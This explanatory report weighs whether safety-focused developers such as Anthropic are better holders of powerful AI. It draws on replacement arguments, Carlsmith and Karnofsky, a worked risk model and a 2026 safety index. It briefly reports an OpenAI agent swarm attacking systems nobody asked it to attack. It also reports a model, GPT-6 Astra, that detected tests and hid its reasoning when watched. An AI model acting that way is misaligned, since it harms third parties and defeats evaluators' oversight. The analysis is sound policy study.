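# Whether safety-focused developers are the better holders of powerful AI

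## The claim and the argument behind it

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Several of these companies warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but they keep building it. They usually defend this by arguing that powerful AI will arrive whatever any one company does, so it is better for developers who take the danger seriously to get there early than for careless or malicious people to do so. This argument played a part in the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers. It also bears on whether a company that has a dangerous model should publish it, sell access to it or keep it back.

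Anthropic makes the claim in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. The company acknowledges that its position is peculiar, since it is developing a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. It sees no contradiction in this and calls the strategy "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. Commercial success is part of the strategy, because revenue pays for research on frontier models and Anthropic expects success to give it more influence on policy and industry norms.

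The argument defends building powerful AI as a second-best option, given that Anthropic expects others to build it anyway. It does not extend to a world where everyone could agree to wait. *Claude's Constitution* later concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and under less commercial pressure.

In this report, a "safety-focused" developer is a frontier developer that says preventing catastrophe is one of its main purposes and makes some sacrifices for it. This definition does not assume that such developers are better holders of powerful AI. Whether Anthropic or any other company meets it is part of the dispute.

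### From OpenAI's founding to Anthropic's bet

The reasoning is older than Anthropic. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The emails came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprinted them in its issue *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. According to Fortune (2023), Musk hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google's dominance in AI. Tom's Hardware quotes his fear that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual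 work).

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote in their announcement (OpenAI, 2015) that nobody could say when human-level AI might come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. Fortune (2015) contrasted the new group with Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, where commercial interests ultimately guided research.

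The founders' remedy was to get to the front and then share. They promised to encourage publication and to share any patents, and they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible." The copy that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted on the same day has a slightly different ending, "as is possible safely", and OpenAI's present page lacks the last word. Anthropic later took over the first half of the plan and, for models with dangerous capabilities, turned away from the second. (A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm if someone misused it or lost control of it, such as expert cyberattack or help with biological weapons.)

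Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, asked who would define the good outcome, in remarks that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) posted four days after the launch. He also said that removing the profit motive does not remove every way for things to go wrong. OpenAI did not stay free of the profit motive for long. In its account of the quarrel with Musk, OpenAI says its leaders came to see that AGI would need far more resources than they had imagined, and that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Anyone who wants to hold the most powerful models has to pay for them, and this has pulled both companies towards commerce.

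Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model. The company's first full statement of strategy, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), makes a rather different argument from the one in the constitution, based mainly on the needs of research. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so an institution studying them must have such models and must also put safety first. If making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. Anthropic also reported that it held back the first Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research, from public release until the model was no longer so far ahead of what others offered.

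The 2023 argument is that safety researchers need frontier models, and the 2026 argument is that someone worse would otherwise take the lead. A person could accept the first and doubt the second. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the most recent version in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI gives up its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that Anthropic has looked for a middle way. He now thinks the middle way requires the industry to slow down.

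### What it means to hold a model

A developer trains a model from scratch by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data, adjusting the model's weights a little at each step. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that encode what the model has learned. Anthropic's 2023 statement lists training data, computation and better algorithms as three ingredients of progress. People in the field call the computation "compute" and often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

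Answering one request with a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. Fine-tuning adapts a model by training it a little further on new examples. A company might do this to make a model better at chemistry, or an attacker might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Most of the expense is in the initial training, which a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to pay for.

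The holder of a model is whoever controls its weights and decides who may use it and for what. Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT are not holders. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this kind of access is not enough even for safety researchers, who need to look inside a model and retrain it.

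An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, people can then use, inspect and fine-tune the model, but they don't necessarily get the full training code or data. The release is also permanent because, as The Next Web notes, a company can withdraw a product but not a file that thousands of people already have.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | Can the developer take it back? |
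|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers from the model, under the developer's rules | Yes |
| Restricted | The same, for chosen users only | Yes |
| Open-weight | The weights, to run, study and adapt | No |

Keeping a model's weights private does not stop other developers from gaining the same ability. A developer with enough data and compute can train an equally capable model without access to the first. A cheaper method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, copying part of its ability without needing its weights. Willison, a programmer who follows the industry closely, quotes a July 2026 open letter from technology companies that defends distillation as a widely used technique. In a statement by Amodei the same month, Anthropic wrote that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few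 months of the American frontier.

### Better than whom

Altman compared OpenAI with Google. Askell and colleagues compare Anthropic with less careful developers, while the rivals in Amodei's September essay are authoritarian powers. The claim may hold against some of these rivals but not others.

The fear about a careless developer is that it will cause harm by accident, either because its model acts against its wishes or because it releases a model before understanding it. Amodei cites an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack, and he says that milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. A careful developer can make its own models less likely to do this, but that doesn't make a careless company's models safer unless that company copies its methods, by choice or because a government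 makes it.

Malicious actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups, could misuse powerful AI. Few of them could train a frontier model, so they need someone else's. A careful holder can directly help prevent misuse by refusing to serve them, watching for abuse and guarding the weights, but only until an equally capable model is free to download. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defenders would need years to respond.

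States bring the danger of coercion, which Amodei ranks above misuse in his July statement. He warns that an authoritarian government might build stronger models than the United States has, then use them for permanent military superiority or for deep repression at home. He adds that the most dangerous model may be one that such a government trains in secret, which no company's release policy could affect. States can also steal from developers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, a report on the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, says the company fears theft by nation-states and company insiders, among others. And a government can put legal pressure on a developer in its own country. Against a hostile state, then, the case for a careful developer depends much less on how it treats customers than on whether it stays ahead and keeps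 its model weights secure.

### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Someone will build it anyway. This is a replacement argument, the claim that refusing to do something harmful changes little because someone else will do it. Altman's email supports only a weaker point. One can believe that humanity will build powerful AI eventually and still think that the withdrawal of a leading developer would delay it by years.

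2. A safety-focused developer really is more careful, in intention and in ability. Good intentions have to survive competition and the wishes of investors. Ability is a separate matter, since Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that no one knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of critical notes, objected that founders, funders and staff would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that the company had not explained how it would resist them.

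3. Its presence at the front does more good than the added speed does harm. The good includes safety research and what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which one developer's good practice presses others to match it. The harm is that the race gains another strong competitor. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated work might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the trade-off a balancing act. Matuschak wanted to know why other laboratories would pay any attention to its safety work.

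4. Its hold lasts long enough to matter. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave vetted organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix security flaws. What such a step buys is time. A few weeks might cover some urgent repairs, but hardly a new vaccine.

5. Its hold does not create an equal danger. The constitution counts among the worst outcomes an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of people using AI, and it names Anthropic and its employees as possible culprits. OpenAI's founders met this problem early. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing also for Greg Brockman, told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", though they had set up OpenAI to prevent a dictatorship. At Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders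 to go on running the company more or less indefinitely after it sells shares. The Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), observes that ordinary shareholders will have to trust seven people to do right by humanity.

The argument needs all five premises, which makes it more fragile than it sounds in one sentence. If a reader gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. This figure only illustrates how quickly moderate doubts add up, since the premises are not independent and the conclusion could be true for some other reason.

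The premises can also be partly true, and they affect one another. If a developer's absence would delay dangerous AI by two years, the first premise is still partly true, but the loss of that delay has to be weighed against the good the developer does. A long lead makes the fourth premise easier to believe and the fifth harder, because a company that alone holds a decisive ability for years has more power to abuse.

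The claim also depends on how strong a position the careful developer must have. The constitution refers to safety-focused labs "at the frontier", which is compatible with several careless rivals of equal ability, whereas Altman wanted someone other than Google to do it "first." Research and influence on policy may require only a place near the front. Withholding a dangerous model works only while nobody else offers the same thing, and keeping a capability away from terrorists requires every holder of it to be careful. Evidence for the modest version of the claim, which needs careful developers only near the front, is therefore not evidence for the more ambitious versions.

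Anthropic's leadership accepts the whole argument, and OpenAI's founders accepted an early form of it. Those who reject it include critics who regard Anthropic as an ordinary company racing for capability (*What could be more topical on the EAF*) and advocates of open models who hold that competition and science depend on broad access (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). OpenAI does not fit neatly into either camp. It joined Anthropic in warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, but within days Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) listed it among the signatories of the letter against restricting them. Anthropic writes in its constitution that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with its strategy.

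## Whether someone else would build it anyway

Altman told Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. Using this prediction to justify founding a company also requires the moral claim that it is acceptable to do a dangerous thing if others will do it anyway. A replacement argument combines the two. The prediction may be wrong, and the moral claim may be wrong even if the prediction is right.

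### Glover's weapons scientist

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he refuses, someone else will take the job. Defenders of British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid reasoned the same way. If this excuse is a good one, it also covers contract killers and chief torturers, since someone else will always apply for those jobs. Most people would not take it seriously in those cases, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as Glover does, will find it hard to refute.

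The usual reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doubts that this helps because, as the philosopher David Lyons argued, the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But the full description of the scientist's act is taking a job that an equally able person would otherwise take, and if everyone did that, the world would have just as many chemical weapons as before. One can leave the other applicants out of the description, but following a test that ignores what others would do can lead to disaster. For example, a country in a balance of terror that ignored how other countries would respond might disarm alone and be annihilated.

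Glover thinks the better reply is to count the side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful work, whereas the person who would have replaced him may not care whether his next project is useful. Taking the job makes the field a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while refusing it on principle makes it a little less so. Refusing also lets him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Accepting the job and then working as slowly as he can would mean years of deception, which may spread to the rest of his life.

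These effects do not always favour refusal. Glover describes an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. He contrasts this scientist with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose dissent could matter enormously. A leading AI developer is much more like Russell, because governments and rivals would notice if it stopped, whether or not it should.

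He also thinks people underrate what he calls spirals, in which each choice changes the choices that follow. In a run on a currency, a loss of buyers lowers confidence, which drives away more buyers. An AI company's entry could start a spiral by drawing in money and imitators, and its departure could start one in the other direction. Whether leading developers speed up their rivals is a separate empirical question.

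Some people would refuse the job whatever the consequences. Glover takes their motto from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, let it even rule the world, but not through me. He objects that the refuser keeps clean hands but other people will probably suffer as a result. He tests this on a case from Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller will shoot one. Glover admires the revulsion that would make the traveller refuse, but thinks refusal would be the wrong decision.

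Anthropic's argument is more like the traveller's choice than the scientist's. The scientist claims only that his taking the job makes things no worse, while Anthropic claims that its taking part makes things better, which needs more evidence. But the traveller knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, whereas an AI company has to guess, and it earns money if its guess favours taking part.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, describes the worry that people who accept this sort of reasoning will rationalise terrible behaviour with specious claims that it changes nothing. In the case of AI, every developer can use the argument, and each is part of the "someone else" in its rivals' version, so the prediction that others will build powerful AI comes true partly because so many people act on it.

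### Full replacement, partial replacement and delay

A more recent discussion of the arms trade shows how much one must know to predict that someone else would supply the buyer. In 2014, after Hong Kong's police had used British tear gas on democracy protesters, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and points out that the existence of another seller does not prove that a sale makes no difference. That depends on how much the buyer wants and when, how much the other sellers can deliver, what they charge, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. Buyers usually have some reason for choosing one supplier over another, such as price or quality, so it is sensible to presume that the sale does make a difference. An additional seller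 can also push prices down, leaving an oppressive government with more weapons than it would otherwise have had.

When a supplier withdraws, the result can be full replacement, partial replacement or delay. In full replacement, another supplier delivers the same goods in the same quantity at the same time, so the withdrawal changes nothing directly. Only this outcome supports the claim that refusing is pointless. In partial replacement, the substitute is scarcer, more expensive, weaker or otherwise different. In delay, the same goods arrive later.

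It would be remarkable for rivals to fully replace a frontier developer, because they would have to absorb its researchers, computers and investors' money, and then reach the same abilities on the same dates. Even Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and defends its strategy, does not expect full replacement. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he imagined that everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies. He expected a slight slowdown, because the remaining companies would take up the investment and much of the talent, but not all of it. A participant in a later online debate thought that a refusal by Anthropic's researchers alone would slow the work meaningfully, because so few people really understand it. Both are informed guesses that nobody can test.

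Even a short delay could be valuable if people used it well. For example, safety researchers might learn to control the systems that others are about to build, or governments might agree on rules. Karnofsky fears that the delay would mainly hand the lead to a company that would waste the time, in which case it would be worth much less. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but thinks it would be bad on balance if the careful people left.

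Christensen also distinguishes substitutive harms, as when a bullet from one supplier takes the place of a bullet from another, from additive ones. For example, people beaten by the police may suffer a new insult each time another country arms those police, even if the number of weapons stays the same. The distinction also applies to AI, where the risk from a new developer may replace a rival's or add to it.

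### Carlsmith's uneasy defence

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, and became one of the best-known writers on the subject. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and *Claude's Constitution* lists him as an author. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains the decision, but it concedes so much to Anthropic's critics that some readers took it for an argument against going.

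He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it. He also thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk. He writes that this leaves only one kind of viable justification for trying to build it, that someone else may build it otherwise. He adds in a note that people can easily abuse this justification, for instance when they want to be part of the action.

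Carlsmith also thinks that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk." This claim is about what society should permit, and it applies to careful and careless companies alike. He supports using agreements and enforcement, which he calls capability restraint, to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* focuses on this idea, and in it he again speaks for himself and not for his employer.

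As Carlsmith uses it, the premise that someone else would build superintelligence anyway is a claim about present politics, so it could stop being true. If governments could reliably prevent everyone from building superintelligence, the only justification he accepts for building it would disappear. A company that relies on the premise has a special reason to help make it false. Carlsmith says Anthropic should be ready to take part in such efforts. Even without them, he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or published safety research. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

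His reason for joining is a provisional view that Anthropic does more good than harm. He feels worse about the present AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. The benefits he sees include safety research on frontier models, public demonstrations of alarming behaviour, better industry practice and support for suitable regulation. He weighs these against a faster race, earlier arrival of dangerous systems and the company's own contribution to risky deployment. He distrusts any story in which Anthropic cripples its business to do the right thing, and he is less sure of his overall verdict than he would like to be.

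Carlsmith is also wary of comparing today's world with one without Anthropic, because that requires imagining what all its staff would be doing instead. Some might be making another AI company more careful, and others might be working for governments or non-profits. Anthropic has attracted so much of the safety field's talent that he counts this as one of the arguments that it could be doing net harm, and as a reason the comparison might mislead. The point is easy to miss because we can see Anthropic's safety research but not the work its researchers would have done elsewhere.

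Carlsmith then considers an objection from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by competing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. If AI development is like that, perhaps a developer should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and stop. Some decision theorists argue more precisely that when other people reason much as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs, so you should choose as though deciding for all of you. Carlsmith replies that some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would continue whatever anyone else did. Their decisions do not depend on the kind of reasoning that might lead Anthropic to stop, so Anthropic would be stopping without them.

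Karnofsky told Wiblin more bluntly that if tigers are trying to kill you in the wilderness and you try to kill them, you have not betrayed anyone in a prisoner's dilemma. He believes too many people in the industry either do not believe the risks are real or do not mind them. In his view, these people would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier.

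The reply is a good answer to the idea that if one developer stopped, everyone else would too. It is weaker against partial coordination, since a slowdown by several leading companies could be worthwhile even if others carried on. The attitudes it relies on may also have changed since 2025. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no laboratory has solved monitoring and alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down in the same month. Hoping for a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, and neither man speaks for every rival, but it is harder than it was in 2025 to describe all of Anthropic's competitors as unwilling to slow down.

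### Leave in public, or stay and set an example?

One challenge to the replacement argument accepts that a company's exit might not slow AI much directly. *A frontier AI company should shut down* (Dickens, June 2026) proposes that any one of the frontier companies close and announce that it was too afraid of building the thing that kills everyone. Dickens argues that this would show governments that the company meant what it had said about extinction. Several developers have said that they might prefer to go slower but that others would go ahead anyway, and the closure would suggest to them that coordination is possible. Dickens does not expect one closure to solve the problem, but he thinks it would be better than racing while doing some safety research on the side.

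This is the Russell case from Glover's paper, applied to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Dickens also disputes Anthropic's 2023 argument that safety researchers need frontier models of their own. He says much of the work does not require the newest models, and researchers could study existing ones or arrange access to those of other companies. Instead of closing, a company could spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out.

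Readers who answered *A frontier AI company should shut down* on the forum LessWrong were often sympathetic but raised problems. One expected a rival's chief executive to seek investment the morning after the closure, saying that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had closed, but that the rival had a new safety technique. Another expected the United States government to demand the weights, the chips and the research on grounds of national security, which would pass the company's work to another holder. Someone else put the odds of that at about even. People might also think the company was making excuses because it could not win. Nobody in the discussion could name a precedent, such as a tobacco company that closed once everyone knew what smoking does.

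Some of these objections depend on which company leaves. A struggling developer would look as if it were giving up, but one with rising revenue and eager investors would be much harder to dismiss. The fear that rivals would inherit everything also applies less to a milder proposal from the same discussion, that a company stop training more capable models but keep selling its existing ones. It would keep its staff, its income and models to study. But its influence would presumably fade as customers moved to stronger models, and people would find a gradual retreat easier to ignore than a closure. Dickens sees only a minimal chance that any company will shut down under present circumstances.

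Karnofsky's case for staying also rests on changing what other people do. He told Wiblin that a careful company at the frontier can reduce risk in three ways. It can develop safety measures so cheap and practical that competitors adopt them, such as classifiers that make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It can attract good recruits by being responsible, which presses competitors to improve. And it can tell the world what powerful models do, including what goes wrong. He also thinks a company can try out policies that regulators might later impose on everyone. Wiblin notes in his introduction that Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives Karnofsky a large personal stake in the answer.

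These three routes depend on being at the frontier to different degrees. Evidence about the strongest models may have to come from someone who has them, and ambitious engineers may care how close their employer is to the frontier, but a cheap safety technique could come from a university. Karnofsky's favourite comparison is the campaign against cages for hens, which Open Philanthropy funded. Activists asked companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and because the change was cheap, a handful of protesters was often enough. By his rough estimate, companies have since kept at least half of those promises. The example supports his view that firms will accept inexpensive improvements, but the activists applied the pressure from outside, without producing eggs themselves. Karnofsky also doesn't think that example and persuasion are enough, since he sees no way to reach a really low level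 of risk without government policy.

### One dangerous holder or many

The following invented example shows how the answer depends on the kind of danger. Two developers are each about to build a dangerous AI system, and each has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. A third developer, whose risk would be 4 percent, is deciding whether to build one too.

Suppose first that only the first holder matters, because it either causes the catastrophe or becomes strong enough to prevent anyone else from causing one. With two equally fast developers that each carry a 10 percent risk, the total risk is 10 percent. If the careful developer, with its 4 percent risk, joins and all three are equally likely to be first, the total falls to 8 percent, the average of 10, 10 and 4. The extra competition might make the original two more reckless. If their risk rises to *r* percent each, the total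 becomes (2*r* + 4)/3, which exceeds 10 percent only when *r* is above 13. The careful developer can therefore make its rivals somewhat more reckless and still reduce the total risk.

Now suppose that any one holder can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do, and that the risks are independent. The chance that both original developers avoid disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the total risk is 19 percent. Adding the careful developer lowers the chance that all three avoid it to 0.81 × 0.96 = 0.7776, which raises the total risk to 22.2 percent. To bring the total back to 19 percent, the careful developer would have to lower each rival's risk from 10 percent to about 8.1 percent.

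| What matters | Risk with two developers | Risk after the careful one joins | Rivals' risk at which joining changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first holder | 10% | 8% | 13% each |
| Every holder | 19% | 22.2% | about 8.1% each |

Two people can agree completely about how careful each company is and still disagree about whether the careful one should exist. If the outcome depends only on who gets powerful AI first, the careful company's own caution is most of the argument for it. If the outcome depends on everyone who has powerful AI, caution only limits the harm the company adds, and the company must influence the others to do any good. Evidence that Anthropic is careful therefore strongly supports its existence in the first case but settles very little in the second.

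The right model depends on the threat. If the danger is that the first superintelligence will escape control or give its owner lasting dominance, only the first holder may matter. Misuse by terrorists fits the other model better, because they need just one developer that is lax about screening customers or securing its weights, and falling training costs will probably lead to many holders. Anthropic worries about both dangers, so its argument may succeed for one and fail for the other.

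The benefit of joining also depends heavily on the careful developer's chance of being first. Suppose it joins but has only a one in ten chance of winning. In the first-holder model, the risk then falls only from 10 percent to 9.4 percent, and a rise in the rivals' risk to about 10.7 percent would cancel the gain. A company that wants only to be near the front, so that it can do research and advise governments, therefore has much less room to speed up the race without increasing the overall risk than a company that expects to lead it.

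Carlsmith's warning about staff also applies here, because the 10 percent baseline assumes that the careful people would otherwise have had no effect. If they would instead have joined one of the two original developers and lowered its risk to 6 percent, the first-holder total without the new company would have been 8 percent, the same as with it. If they would have lowered that developer's risk further, founding the company increased the total.

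The careful newcomer might also replace a rival by driving it out of the race, in which case the every-holder risk would fall from 19 percent to 13.6 percent. A three in eight chance of doing so would be enough to break even. But Anthropic's founding did not remove OpenAI, and when a customer switches to Claude, other developers still have their models.

An exit can pass the same test. If the careful developer has already joined and now leaves, the first-holder risk rises from 8 percent to 10. For Dickens's proposal to reduce that risk, the departure would have to frighten the remaining two developers into bringing their own risk below 8 percent. In the every-holder model, the exit lowers the total risk from 22.2 to 19 percent before anyone reacts.

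The every-holder model assumes that developers' disasters are independent, which probably makes it too harsh on newcomers. If all developers use similar methods and the main danger is a hidden flaw in those methods, their disasters overlap. In the extreme case, where the careful developer would fail only when the others were failing too, its arrival adds nothing to the total risk. Another reason for hope, according to Karnofsky, is that several responsible companies could use their AI systems to detect and stop rogue ones. He told Wiblin that the side with 90 percent of the resources has usually won. In this example, such a defence would have to prevent just under one in five of the catastrophes the two rivals would otherwise cause. That might be realistic against a rogue program on a computer network, but it looks much harder against a virus if Amodei is right that an attacker could be ready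 quickly while defenders needed years.

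## What makes a developer safety-focused, and how anyone can tell

The last example assumed that the careful developer had a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Nobody can look up such a figure for a real company, so outsiders have to judge by what a developer says, what it gives up, and what it is bound to do even if its leaders change their minds.

Statements about safety are the weakest evidence, because a careless company can easily publish the same words. Sacrifices such as stopping a training run or giving up a contract are harder to fake, since a company that cares little about safety has little reason to make them. But a company that made a sacrifice last year may refuse to make a bigger one next year. A binding rule could solve that problem, provided someone other than the company's managers can enforce it.

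None of these tests measures skill. A company could pass all three and still lose control of a model, because good intentions don't make a safety method work.

### What the companies say, and how outsiders grade them

By 2026 the leading developers were saying similar things about safety. OpenAI's November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development by the middle of the year, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause.

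These endorsements committed the companies to little. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), each would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its index, published in July 2026, it used public documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Robert Trager of Oxford and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. As in American schools,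 an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The grades for the five American developers are below, counting London-based Google DeepMind as part of Google. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.65 (F) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
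| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Anthropic came first, but only 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, which was 1.63 points ahead of xAI. The panel graded the top three much closer to one another than to xAI. If Anthropic mainly takes business and influence from OpenAI, these grades only modestly support the view that its existence makes the world safer. They support that view more strongly if Anthropic mainly displaces xAI.

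The grades are also low in absolute terms. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than people. The panel called the industry's efforts in this area entirely inadequate. The index suggests that Anthropic is less dangerous than its rivals. That is enough if only the first holder of powerful AI matters, but grades this low offer little reassurance if every holder does.

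The index is a limited test of conduct. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, and companies earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, which xAI did not do. A developer that publishes a great deal will therefore tend to score well. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the summer's most serious incidents and the pauses that followed them.

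Still, the experts looked beyond the documents. They found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. At xAI, they found no sign of a meaningful safety team and no procedure for deciding to hold back a model after a worrying test result. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with a more detailed safety framework, but the institute says the company undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

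### What they have given up

Anthropic made its earliest sacrifice in 2022, when it kept the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known. Anthropic might have become widely known first, but it was a small company then, and nobody can know how the public would have received Claude. The explanation of Anthropic's motives also comes from the company itself.

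More recently, Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. The Future of Life Institute reports the refusal, along with its panel's criticism of the company's remaining military work. But when a reporter pressed Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He said the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a person had made the final decision.

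OpenAI made its largest sacrifices in the second half of 2026. In August, after a swarm of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September, after further incidents, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a pause it says came "at a real competitive cost". It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes that decision to a poor showing in safety evaluations.

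A company indifferent to safety might have avoided some of these costs. But OpenAI stopped after things had gone wrong, when it also had to worry about lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. Any large company might do the same after an accident. OpenAI's release of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is evidence against it being safety-focused. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, safety testers found that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

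Anthropic presents its latest delay as a precaution. On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the start of pretraining (the expensive initial stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that Amodei denied any security incident had prompted the delay. He promised to wait longer if the work was not good enough by January.

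Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, adds that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. This is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build its successor. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and began moving more than 100 others. It had about 5,300 employees in September, so the moves affect perhaps 2 or 3 percent of them, though a larger share of its technical staff.

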